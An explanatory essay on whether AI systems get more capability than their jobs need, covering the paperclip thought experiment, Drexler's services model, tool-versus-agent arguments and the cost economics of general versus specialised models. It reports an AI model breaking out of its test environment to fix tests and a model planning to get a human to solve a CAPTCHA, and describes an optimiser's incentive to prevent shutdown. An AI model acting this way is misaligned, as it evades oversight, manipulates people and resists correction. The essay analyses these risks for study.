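# Would AI systems be built with far more capability than their jobs need?

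## What does it mean for a system to be more capable than its job needs?

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for particular jobs, such as answering questions about parcels, reading X-rays or taking food orders. Some of these systems can do only their one job. Others run on models that can also write essays, translate contracts and debug software, although the job requires none of this. Whether deployers choose the more capable kind depends partly on engineering and cost. Their choice also comes up in arguments about AI risk, because several well-known stories of dangerous AI begin with an immensely powerful system doing something trivial.

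The best known of these stories concerns paperclips. In the popular telling, a company gives an AI the job of making paperclips, and the AI grows into a superintelligence (a system that far outperforms people at nearly all kinds of thinking) and turns everything within reach into paperclips. The technology news site The Register (2015) told roughly this version, in which the owners want a few factories and a more profitable business but risk getting a universe of nothing but paperclips. The usual reply is that nobody would give a superintelligence that job, because its owner would have it design drugs or trade shares, and a company that wanted paperclips would buy a wire-bending machine.

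### Where the paperclips come from

Writers usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for the thought experiment. Bostrom was not proposing a sensible use for such a machine. The same essay lists technologies he expected a superintelligence to develop, including very powerful computers, advanced weapons and space travel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), remembers an earlier version of the paperclip thought experiment. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a podcast transcript, he traces it to a mailing list and says he thinks it was his own, though it "could still be Bostrom". Somebody had argued that people should not stand in the way of minds smarter than themselves, since whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. Yudkowsky answered that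 such a mind might end up with a more or less random goal, and that what best satisfied it might be a tiny molecular shape that happened to look like a paperclip. This version has no factory, and nobody asks for paperclips.

Other people added the factory as they retold the story, and Yudkowsky dislikes it for much the same reason as the sceptics do. He expects the first general AI to come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, just as the first aeroplane came from people trying to build one and not from a junk heap. He says the people there are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He worries instead that they may fail to give the system the goal they intended, or fail to make it keep that goal.

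Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference page on a discussion site for AI safety research, calls the factory story an outer alignment failure, in which people specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's version is an inner alignment failure, in which people specify one goal but the system's internal processes converge on another. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Bostrom wanted to shift attention from hostile organisations with evil plans to a powerful, nonhuman agent that lacks common sense.

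All the versions rest on two claims, which Yudkowsky set out in a 2016 talk at Stanford, MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Goal orthogonality is the claim that very good decision-making can serve almost any goal that a system can evaluate and search for, such as making paperclips or diamonds. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will take similar early steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Yudkowsky compares this to a traveller who first takes a ride to the airport, whether they are going to Toronto or Tokyo.

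Both claims are conditional: if a very capable agent had such a goal, it could pursue the goal well, and the pursuit would be dangerous. Neither depends on who employs the system or for what. To refute them, a critic would have to show that the agent could not have the goal, or that pursuing it would be harmless. No sensible firm would assign the job, which is a fair objection to the factory story as a forecast but does not refute either claim.

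The objection does raise the question of whether people will match a system's capability to its job, which the thought experiment was never meant to answer. Some researchers have expected that they will. In Eric Drexler's services model, for instance, advanced AI is a large collection of services, each with a limited task.

It would matter if they did not, and the same Stanford talk contains a simple illustration of why. Take a robot whose job is to fill a cauldron, and score every outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty:

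U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty.

For a robot that can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, this crude score does little harm, because the outcome that scores highest is also the one its owner wants. A more capable robot has more options. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, so another bucket always raises the probability slightly, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Only the robot's capability has changed, not its job or its score. Yudkowsky borrowed the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* and concedes that fiction is not evidence. The argument is that extra capability can do harm in an agent that maximises a fixed score, and not every capable system need be such an agent.

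### Level and breadth

A system can be more capable than its job needs in level or in breadth. Level is how well it does a given kind of work, and breadth, or generality, is how many kinds of work it can do.

A chess engine has level without breadth, since it can beat any human player but can't take a food order. In the MIRI conversation, Harris gives the even simpler example of a phone's calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic. Yudkowsky's example is a pair of programs from the company DeepMind. AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go better than the human champion but could learn nothing else. Its successor, AlphaZero, had a simpler design with less built-in knowledge of Go, so DeepMind could run the same learning process again on chess. Within about a day it was playing in the range of the best chess programs, though people later argued about whether the program it played against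 was at full strength. The learning process was broad enough to work for both games, but each run produced a program that could play only one.

A small, cheap chatbot has breadth but not a high level of skill. It can draft a letter, summarise an article, explain a point of physics and find a simple bug in a program, but a competent professional would do each of these better. A broad system can also be much better at some tasks than others. Harris points out that a general AI with a calculator's skill built in would be far better than people at arithmetic from the start, regardless of how well it did everything else.

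People tend to confuse skill at one task with general ability because the two go together in humans. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn many other things. Chollet argues that a machine can become skilled without this ability, because its makers can bring it to almost any level of skill at one task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enormous amounts of training data. Even superb chess play may therefore reveal nothing about what else the machine could do.

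*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a more recent independent monograph by Boris Kriuk (2026), contains a similar-sounding line: "Capability and narrowness are independent axes." Kriuk calls a system narrow if a person has to change it whenever new circumstances call for new behaviour, not if it can do few kinds of work. By that standard, a language model that performs hundreds of tasks is still narrow if engineers must rewrite its instructions for each new setting. Kriuk gets his independent axes from this definition and reports no experiments, so the line is not evidence of how often real systems combine a high level of capability with little breadth, or the reverse.

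Kriuk's definition describes fairly well what happens when a firm uses a general system for a small job. Staff write instructions that limit the system to that job and revise them when the job changes. The deployment is narrow in his sense, although the model behind it is as broad as before.

Surplus capability is anything a deployed system can do that its job doesn't require. The surplus can be in level, as when an app that teaches children chess runs an engine strong enough to beat the world champion, or in breadth, as when a restaurant chatbot reportedly wrote computer code for a customer. Abilities that the deployer has told the system not to use also count, because the system could still use them if the instruction fails.

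### Why hard inputs set the requirement

To judge how much of a system's capability is surplus, we have to know how much the job needs, and the typical case is a poor guide to that. Most restaurant orders and most driving are easy, but a system that could handle only the typical case would do well in a demonstration and then fail in use, because unusual cases come up all the time in large deployments. Suppose, for illustration, that a restaurant chain takes 50,000 orders a day by chatbot and that one in 500 contains something the designers never considered. The chatbot would then get 100 such orders every day.

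A restaurant's ordering bot has to produce only a list of items, quantities and changes, from a menu of perhaps sixty items. But if customers can type whatever they like, its input can be anything in everyday language. A program that searches for keywords could easily handle "Two cheeseburgers, no onions." A customer may also write, "Same as last time, but my son's coming and he can't have sesame, so swap his for something without it, unless the sauce is the problem." To get this right, the bot must look up an earlier order, work out which meal is the son's, identify which ingredients contain sesame, and recognize that the last clause changes the request. Other customers will misspell words, switch languages halfway through, make jokes or change their minds. Some will ask for things the restaurant doesn't sell, and the bot must interpret those requests well enough to refuse them politely.

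Taking food orders looks like a narrow job from the kitchen, but it is broad from the customer's side. Much of a language model's apparent surplus capability, such as its grasp of idiom, allergies and half-finished sentences, is necessary for the job, though its ability to write a sorting algorithm is not. How much of the necessary capability an engineer can get without the rest is a technical question, and the answer is not obvious in advance.

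Kriuk's catalogue of the ways in which inputs drift away from what a system learned shows that the hard cases do not hold still either:

- The inputs may change while the task stays the same, as when customers start using new slang for a dish.
- The mix of correct answers may change, as when a heatwave sends everybody to the cold drinks.
- The meaning of an input may change: "the special" is a different meal this month.
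- Somebody may choose inputs in order to cause a mistake, such as a customer who tries to talk the bot into a free lunch.

Kriuk argues that, for all four, people make the adjustment in present systems by watching for errors and retraining or reconfiguring the model. This affects any estimate of surplus, because staff can supply some of the capability a job needs, and a firm with attentive staff can manage with a weaker model.

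The stakes are higher in driving. If a thousand cars each cover 200 kilometres a day, an event that happens once in 100,000 kilometres will happen to the fleet about twice a day. (These figures are also invented.) The event might be a mattress on the motorway, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a horse that has thrown its rider. Engineers can't list every such event in advance, and a car moving at speed has to respond to whichever one it meets.

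Chollet's scale of generalisation, which ranks systems by their ability to handle unfamiliar situations, shows where such a job falls. The bottom level covers programs that face no novelty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible board. The next level is local generalisation, as when a classifier trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs sorts new photographs of the same kind. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. His examples are a fully self-driving car and a robot that can make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The top level, extreme generalisation, extends to entirely new tasks in many domains, and in 2019 he found it only in living things.

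"Drive the car" and "make the coffee" are very short job descriptions, but both jobs sit one step below the top of Chollet's scale of generalization. In 2019, he thought that even the most advanced systems had arguably not reached that step. That assessment is now old, but the jobs' place on the scale does not depend on it. He adds that a score on a fixed task is a perfectly good measure of a system if people only want it to handle that task as first specified. This is true of chess but not of open-road driving.

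A system needs to handle the hardest input that its deployer can't turn away, pass to a person, or accept getting wrong. That input may be easier than the hardest one the system could ever meet. Whether mistakes on an input are acceptable depends on how often it turns up and how much harm a mistake would do. If the system gets a sauce wrong, the restaurant can give a refund, but a wrong answer about sesame can put a child in hospital. A deployer can also redraw the job so that difficult inputs never arise. If the restaurant replaces the text box with a touchscreen of sixty buttons, the system no longer needs to understand language, and a very simple program will do. Similarly, a shuttle that follows one mapped route at low speed, with a person on call, needs much less capability than a car that may go anywhere.

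### General and specialised models

A general model, which many researchers call a foundation model, has learned from very varied data and can serve many jobs. A specialised model is trained or adapted for a single field or job. The line between them is not sharp, because developers often make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one, which means training it further on data for the job. Deployers can also adapt a general model without further training by using a prompt, a set of written instructions included with each request. A fine-tuned model may keep much of its former breadth, and a prompted one keeps all of it.

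Kriuk, who is not an advocate of narrow systems, grants that a hand-tuned specialist will do more per unit of computation than any general-purpose system when the task is stable, narrow and well understood. The order-taking bot only partly meets those conditions, because its customers vary widely even though its menu is narrow. Computation is also only part of the cost. Making a model has a one-time training cost, and running it has an inference cost that recurs with every use. A specialised model may be much cheaper to run, but somebody has to train it first, whereas a firm can rent an existing general model without training anything.

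## Did researchers expect many narrow systems or a few general ones?

In January 2019, when there were hardly any general models for firms to rent, Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length forecast in which advanced AI consists of a great many systems that each do a limited job. He was arguing against an idea common among people who worried about superintelligence. They tended to imagine it as a single agent with its own goals, which improves itself until nothing can compete with it. Drexler calls this an AGI agent, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He thought people would probably build one eventually, but doubted that they would need to.

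### Drexler's case for services

Drexler begins by observing that developers train an AI system first and then release a fixed version, which can do its job without learning anything further. A person, by contrast, learns and works with the same brain. Drexler compares the released system to an expert who can no longer form long-term memories, because of a drug or a neurological defect, but still solves problems brilliantly. A translation program therefore doesn't have to contain the machinery that produced it, and its developers can use far more computation to make it than it will use on any one document.

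Drexler uses the word "service" for work that a system does for a client. The client can be a person or another program, as when the vision software in a self-driving car gives the planning software a description of the road. He treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, which can also be a service. If a customer wanted something that no existing system could do, development services would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, build and test a new system, and improve it after people had used it. Drexler named this arrangement comprehensive AI services. He meant "comprehensive" to cover as much as the "general" in AGI does, so an economy could have general intelligence in his sense even if no single system in it was general.

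AI research would speed up in the same way as other work. If AI can gradually take over any human task, it can gradually take over the parts of AI research that people still do. Drexler could already point to programs from 2017 that searched for better network designs and training algorithms within limits that people had set. He concluded that advances in AI could speed up further advances without any system having to rewrite itself.

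Drexler expected AI to gain breadth by adding and combining services, as a large organisation does with its staff. A chemicals company employs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They learned their trades separately, and the company would gain little from merging their daily work. Drexler also gave an example of machines dividing labour without anybody planning it. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component passed fragments of each sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands, and during training those networks came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This gives his view limited support, because the developers trained all the networks together as parts of one system. The example shows that specialisation is useful inside a model, which is compatible with there being only a few models.

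The collection of services is meant to feel like one system to the user. Machine-learning software often turns words or pictures into lists of numbers, called vectors, so that similar things get similar numbers. If tasks and services also had vectors, a program could send each request to the service with the closest vector. Drexler pictures services as tiles on a floor, with larger tiles for broader services. Development services are large tiles that cover the gaps, but a customer sent to one has to describe the task more fully and wait while the new system is built.

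Drexler couldn't see what developers would gain by building an AGI agent instead of services. He thought scientific curiosity and old ambitions would attract some people to the idea, but armies and companies compete for results, and services could provide those. Anyone with technology good enough to make a self-improving agent could more easily use it to develop services. They would also keep some advantages of ordinary engineering, since they could test each component separately, reuse the reliable ones, and have independent systems criticise each other's proposals. An AGI agent would have to combine all these functions in one opaque system.

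His argument also implies that surplus capability should shrink over time. If developers optimise a system for both quality and efficiency on a bounded task, the process tends to remove computation that doesn't serve the task. Well-optimised components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." But he thought a system with a narrow task could still need broad knowledge. A translation system might do better with a deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of them. It would still use that knowledge only to translate.

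Drexler qualified the forecast. He thought that AGI would probably arrive unless people prevented it, since so many want to build it, and that comprehensive services would make it easier to build. He saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents. He worried that services working together might behave like an agent that nobody had designed, and that people might deliberately build adaptive agents with open-ended goals such as making money. He also said that the model was partly a recommendation. So an AGI agent could exist without refuting him. He took a greater risk of being wrong when he claimed that broad ability would come from assembling narrower systems, and that the practical reasons for doing anything else were weak.

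### Why people might build general agents anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three reasons why people might build agents that plan and pursue goals: the agents would be useful, the available techniques might favour them, and planning might emerge as a by-product of complexity. Other writers have made similar arguments.

The argument from usefulness was meant to refute Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one without driving the car. Karnofsky described both tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then explains its answer to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky was reassured that programmers can separate the two steps, but they can also recombine them, so they could easily turn a very good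 tool into an agent.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push people to take that step. Customers don't want excellent directions, he points out; they want to be at their destination without having driven. Keeping a person in the process also limits how fast it can go. Suppose a machine handles a fraction p of the original running time and becomes s times faster at its part. By Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

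1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If human checks take up half the time of a share-trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed, while a rival system without human checks doesn't have this limit.

People can also stop being useful as checks. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level did well by choosing among moves the program suggested. He says that from around 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

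Branwen's second argument is that acting makes a system better at learning. A program that can't choose its data will see many examples it learns nothing from, whereas one that can choose may need far fewer. Suppose every point on a line from 0 to 1 is red up to some unknown boundary and blue after it. To locate the boundary to within 0.01, a program that sees random points needs on the order of 100 of them. If it can choose its points, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining interval each time, which takes about seven. In general, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Real problems are rarely this simple, but Branwen also gives larger examples, such as AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, and it became superhuman only after it had played against itself and reached positions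 that were not in those records.

Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except report its conclusions, and an agent that does this is a tool. He says the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He also grants that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computation in training.

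Even if Branwen is right that every firm will want agents, those agents could be narrow. A program that trades shares on its own is an agent even if it can do nothing else, and firms could buy a different agent for each job. Branwen summarises Drexler as predicting that narrow tools will win economically, but Drexler's services include agents with limited tasks.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) contrasts two ways for a system to become good at many things. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task, much as engineers had to invent a separate appliance for each use of electricity. In the generalisation-based approach, a system learns from some tasks and then understands new ones with little or no further training. His example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in a large body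 of text, and it then set records on several other language tasks without any training specific to them. People also generalise this way, since they can run companies and write software even though hardly any of what evolution and childhood taught them was practice for either.

Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and he expected the task-based one to achieve a lot where data is plentiful. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars before the general approach did, and thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. He didn't expect it to work for jobs like that of a chief executive, whose decisions depend on the company's culture, its rivals, governments, and how all of these may change over decades. Nobody can simulate this realistically, and there are far too few executives to learn from, since the training methods of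 the time often needed billions of steps for much simpler tasks. So developers would have to train a system on other, data-rich tasks and rely on its skills carrying over.

This objection to Drexler is stronger than Branwen's because it gives a reason why some services might be impossible to build separately. It also applies to the hard inputs described earlier, since nobody can collect training examples of situations nobody foresaw.

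If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour as a by-product, whether or not engineers want it. One example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In another, an OpenAI model thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. These cases show models finding steps that nobody had listed. They are weaker evidence of lasting goals, since in both the model was working on a task that people had given it. The page also gives a simpler explanation for much of the trend, which is that AI laboratories are trying to make agents because their customers want them.

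### How large is a service?

Even if Drexler was right about services, a single service might still be enormous. The economist Robin Hanson discussed this in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He calls a set of tasks a lump if it would cost much more to split them among separate suppliers. If lumps are small, the economy will have many narrow systems, but if one lump covers most intellectual work, a single service would look very much like the AGI agent that Drexler thought unnecessary.

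Several critics expected more general systems. Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who concluded from computer vision and language processing that a system that learns a whole task from end to end tends to outperform one that people have assembled from parts. Shah thought that comprehensive services would come first, because structured approaches need less computation, but that a single AGI agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Another critic pointed out that if many services need similar faculties, it may be more efficient to build those faculties once and merge the services. Peter McCluskey worried that if people had to check each part of an AI's plan for curing cancer, the cure might be delayed by hours or months, which would be a reason to use an unrestricted agent instead.

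Hanson largely sides with Drexler. He compares Drexler's critics to Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to end with a few gigantic firms. Economists have since found that a company tends to make what must fit closely with its central decisions, or what it can't easily specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Without such reasons to make something in-house, smaller suppliers are usually more efficient, and most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to grow without limit. Hanson thinks that people new to software make a similar mistake when they imagine large programs with little internal structure. Machine-learning systems had less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but he expected systems of much wider scope to need more structure.

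We can apply Hanson's test, which he borrowed from economics, to the restaurant bot. Taking payment is a separate lump, because the bot only has to send an amount and receive a yes or no. Understanding a customer's joke, noticing a spelling mistake and working out what "the sauce is the problem" refers to are much harder to separate, because no one could write a contract that said where one ended and the next began. The test therefore suggests a large lump for language, although Hanson used it to argue for small ones.

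### What general language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. Many readers had taken Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computation as possible, so that automation would spread slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive. By 2023, when much larger models could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, critics could say that this forecast had overlooked foundation models. Training a separate model for each task makes sense when training is cheap, but it is very wasteful when good performance takes an enormous training run, because a developer can train one foundation model and adapt it to each job for a small extra cost.

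One critic illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose that it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Alternatively, a general model costs $999 billion, and each adaptation costs $1 billion. In billions of dollars, the price of automating n tasks is then

separate models: 1,000n
one general model: 999 + n.

Separate models and a general model cost the same for a single task. For ten tasks, the separate models cost $10 trillion and the general model $1.009 trillion. Shared training also makes progress less gradual, since almost nothing is worth automating until the general model exists, and then a great deal is. The critic expected that only a few firms would be able to afford the best models, and that those models' flaws would spread to whatever others built on them. Specialisation would survive mainly because a big general model costs more to run, so firms would compress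 adapted models for simpler jobs such as translation.

In the part of his 2019 report that has held up worst, Drexler expected diminishing returns from stretching one system across the whole range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system could mean on that scale. He also expected general AI to need a conceptual breakthrough, while services would grow out of ordinary development. But language models acquired much of their breadth through ordinary development, mostly by training larger networks on more text.

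Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and accepted much of this. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and had not foreseen that one general technology could provide so many. He conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument from complexity, though not decisively, and that general agents now looked easier to reach than he had thought. But he still defended the idea of AI as services. Developers adapt general models to particular roles through further training and prompts, and this works well because the models are general to begin with. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be more valuable than a system of task-focused ones, and he expected the best applications to combine several models.

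The revised version describes well how firms deploy language models, but it changes what "narrow" means. In the 2019 version, a service is narrow largely because its developers built and optimised it for one kind of work. In the revised version, a model with broad abilities may fill a narrow role. Drexler had earlier expected little surplus capability because optimisation would remove any ability the task didn't need. That reasoning applies much less to a model optimised for thousands of tasks at once.

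Other parts of the 2019 forecast have been more accurate. AI reaches most customers as a service. Developers usually separate training from use, and release fixed versions. AI systems have taken on more of the work of AI research, for instance by generating training data for other models, without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler was also right that there would be many AI systems at work rather than one giant machine, but he didn't foresee that a large share of them would be copies or adaptations of a few models. Ngo came closer, since he expected developers to run many copies of a general system once they had paid to train it.

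Ngo's main prediction has held up so far, since training on broad data gave language models skills that carried over to many other tasks. The AI chief executive he described is still a prediction. Branwen was right that demand would move toward agents, and companies have worked hard to turn language models into them. Within weeks of the 2020 release of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, somebody had connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself. The evidence for Branwen's claim that intelligence depends on agency is less clear. Language models got most of their early breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, which looks like evidence that a system can gain broad abilities without being an agent. Branwen counts this imitation as a form of reinforcement learning (training through rewards for actions), because the text records what human agents did. But that makes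 his thesis hard to test, since nearly any training on human writing would confirm it.

Hanson's record is also mixed. Products built on language models do surround the model with a good deal of other structure, including search engines, databases and ordinary code. But the model itself is a very large lump, and economies of scale in training are the kind of productive efficiency that he agreed could create one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that human-level AI is probably a century or more away and that progress is unlikely to be lumpy enough to bring it without much warning. It is too early to settle either forecast, although one kind of training has produced a jump in the breadth of what systems can do, which should count somewhat against the second.

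### Staying narrow by choice

Some people still expect narrow systems to perform better than general ones. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize run by the philanthropic Future Fund, is an unusual defence of this view because its author, a self-described outsider, also expected AGI within five to ten years. The author thought AGI would be a poor product because a general system needs more training and more safety checks, uses thousands of times more computation, and answers more slowly, since each request runs through an enormous network. The author offers to bet that a thousand different narrow networks will beat a single AGI at a real business or military objective, given equal data, computing power and memory.

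The author might well win that bet when the objective divides neatly into a thousand parts with plenty of data for each. But the terms of the bet leave out the main advantage of a general model, which is that its owner can spread the cost of training over customers with quite different objectives. The terms also assume that someone has already worked out how to divide the objective, which is a large part of the job for Ngo's chief executive.

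The essay also makes a safety argument. Developers freeze a network before they deploy it, so it can't form new memories. The author claims that it therefore can't carry out a plan with several stages, because it doesn't know which stages it has finished. But software around the network can write each completed step to a file and include the file in the next request, so a frozen network can still keep track of its progress. Shah had made the general point, in the passage that Hanson quoted in 2019, that a trained system with access to an external memory may be able to plan even though its training is over.

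Others would limit AI systems even if they performed somewhat worse. In 2025 Anthony Aguirre proposed that developers deliberately build narrow systems, and Yoshua Bengio and several co-authors proposed non-agentic systems, which would not take actions. These proposals don't depend much on whether Drexler's forecast was right, because a society can decide against building something profitable if it can enforce the decision.

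For narrow systems, that proviso is the hardest part to meet. If one general model can serve thousands of jobs, every firm that keeps to narrow systems must pay to train each one separately or give up the jobs that have too little data. A competitor that uses a general model avoids both problems, so individual companies probably wouldn't keep a promise to build only narrow systems for long. A rule would have to bind all of them, and regulators would need a way to tell a narrow system from a general model with a narrow prompt, since the two can look identical to a customer.

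Non-agentic systems face a different difficulty because agents can also use the good predictions and plans that make these systems valuable. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools. It then objects that people will make agents anyway, and that the better the tools are by then, the more dangerous the first capable agents will be. The post also raises the opposite policy of speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that influential agents arrive while the tools available to them are less capable.

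That policy would be reckless unless agents were unavoidable, and the evidence in the post is mainly that machine-learning researchers love making things. Branwen thinks the pressure towards agents will never go away, but allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption. The objection is stronger against a plan that relies only on non-agentic systems. Once a very capable planner exists, its owners also have to stop people from connecting it to something that acts, and Karnofsky's two-step description shows that this connection would take little work.

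## When is a general model the cheaper choice for a narrow job?

The restaurant chain from earlier can rent a general model for a small fee per order, or train its own model on old orders, which costs much more at the start but less per order afterwards. Which option is cheaper depends mostly on how many orders the chain handles. The general model is cheaper when there are too few orders for the savings on each one to cover the extra cost of training.

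### The buyer's comparison

Let F be the cost of building the specialised system and c_n its cost per use. Let a be the cost of setting up the general model and c_g its cost per use. After n uses, the buyer has spent

specialised system: F + c_n × n
general model: a + c_g × n.

The specialised system usually costs more to build and less to run, so F is larger than a, and c_g is larger than c_n. Setting the two totals equal and solving for n gives the break-even point:

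n* = (F − a) / (c_g − c_n).

The top of the fraction is the specialised system's extra upfront cost, and the bottom is what it saves per use. The general model is cheaper up to n* uses, after which the specialised system is cheaper.

In an example with invented figures, the specialised system costs $200,000 to build and $0.001 per order, while the general model costs $5,000 to set up and $0.01 per order. The specialised system costs $195,000 more up front but saves $0.009 per order, so it pays for itself after about 21.7 million orders. The chain, with its 50,000 orders a day, would reach that number in about 14 months, while a single restaurant with 200 orders a day would need nearly 300 years.

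If both per-use prices fell to a fifth of what they were, the specialised system would still be ten times cheaper to run, but it would save only $0.0018 per order. The break-even point would rise to about 108 million orders, which the chain would take almost six years to reach. Cheaper AI therefore favours the general model, even when the specialised one gets cheaper at the same rate, because the saving on each order covers less of the cost of building the specialised system.

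Building the specialised system more cheaply lowers the break-even point. The chain might start from an open model, which its developer lets anyone download and modify, and fine-tune it on old orders. If this cuts F to $20,000, the break-even point at the original prices falls to about 1.7 million orders, or roughly a month of the chain's business. The single restaurant would still need 23 years to reach it. Fine-tuning can leave much of a model's breadth in place, so the specialised system can be the cheaper option and still have more capability than the job needs.

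The formula treats building as a one-time expense, but somebody has to update a specialised model as menus and slang change. If that costs $50,000 a year more than editing a prompt, the chain needs about 5.6 million orders a year just to cover the extra upkeep.

### Mistakes, new work and staff time

Mistakes also cost money, and a buyer can add their expected cost to the price of each use. If the specialised bot gets one more order in a thousand wrong than the general one, and each mistake costs $5, the extra mistakes add half a cent per order. That cuts the specialised bot's saving from $0.009 to $0.004 per order and more than doubles the break-even point, to about 49 million orders. If the specialised bot is more accurate, its saving grows and the break-even point falls.

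A buyer may also want to give the system new work later. The chain might decide, for example, that its bot should also answer emails about allergens. Adding this job would take another prompt with a general model, at perhaps $5,000, but might take another $200,000 with specialised systems. Suppose the chain thinks there is an even chance that it will want one such extra job, and that the job is too small for per-use prices to matter. The expected extra cost of choosing specialised systems is then half of $195,000, or $97,500. Adding this to the top of the fraction raises the break-even point from 21.7 to 32.5 million orders. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open option value, and it can give a firm a sound reason to pay for breadth that it isn't using yet.

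For small buyers, staff time probably matters more than either of these. The single restaurant pays the general model's owner $2 a day, or $730 a year. A model that did the same job at a tenth of the price would save it $657 a year. If an engineer charges $100 an hour, seven hours of comparing and testing models would cost more than the first year's saving. The restaurant therefore has little reason to look for a weaker model, even if an adequate one is already on sale.

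*Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026) used four language models to score what Japanese listed companies write about their environmental and social records. One was an OpenAI model in its reasoning mode, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It cost $0.849 per company, against $0.151 for the other three models together without reasoning, and the benefit was limited. But scoring 199 companies would cost about $169 with the expensive model and $30 with the other three, and an analyst could easily spend $139 worth of time deciding which to use. With a million documents, the difference would be about $700,000, and somebody would certainly check whether the expensive model was needed.

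At low volumes, a firm can sensibly pay several times more than it needs to for capability, because the total bill may be too small to be worth reducing. This is one reason a firm might use a very capable system for a small job if the system already exists.

### One model, many customers

The seller's costs explain why the general model is available so cheaply. If training costs T, each use costs c to run, and all customers together make N uses, the seller's average cost per use is

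T/N + c.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that training a general model costs $1 billion. Over a trillion uses, training adds a tenth of a cent to each use. If the restaurant chain trained the same model for itself and used it for 21.7 million orders, training would add about $46 to each order. The average cost falls as volume grows, which is called an economy of scale.

General models also have economies of scope, which exist when one producer can make two products together for less than it costs to make them separately:

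C(A and B) < C(A) + C(B).

The $999 billion general model described earlier was an extreme, invented case. In a more modest case, an order-taking bot and a parcel-tracking bot both have to understand spelling mistakes and sarcasm, so a developer can pay to build that ability once and sell it for both jobs.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives an idea of how much it can matter whether costs are shared. It summarises a 2024 study that compared the cost of computer vision systems (software that interprets images) with the wages of people doing the same tasks. The researchers used a US government database of occupations to identify 414 tasks that such software could take over. They then asked people who did these tasks how accurate a system would have to be, and estimated the cost of making one that accurate.

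In one of their examples, a small bakery employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each, and they spend about 6% of their time checking ingredient quality. A vision system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. A large industrial bakery might do enough checking to justify the cost. The researchers call the size at which the system breaks even its minimum viable scale, which plays the same role as n* here.

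If each firm had to pay for its own system, only 23% of vision work would be worth automating, measured by the wages paid for it. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If suppliers sold shared systems to whole industries at competitive prices, as much as 88% would be worth automating. These estimates are based on 2022 wages and on vision models that each buyer had to customise at considerable expense. Today's general models accept pictures along with a written prompt, which may have removed some of that expense, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The large gap between 23% and 88% still shows that sharing systems can greatly increase how much work is worth automating.

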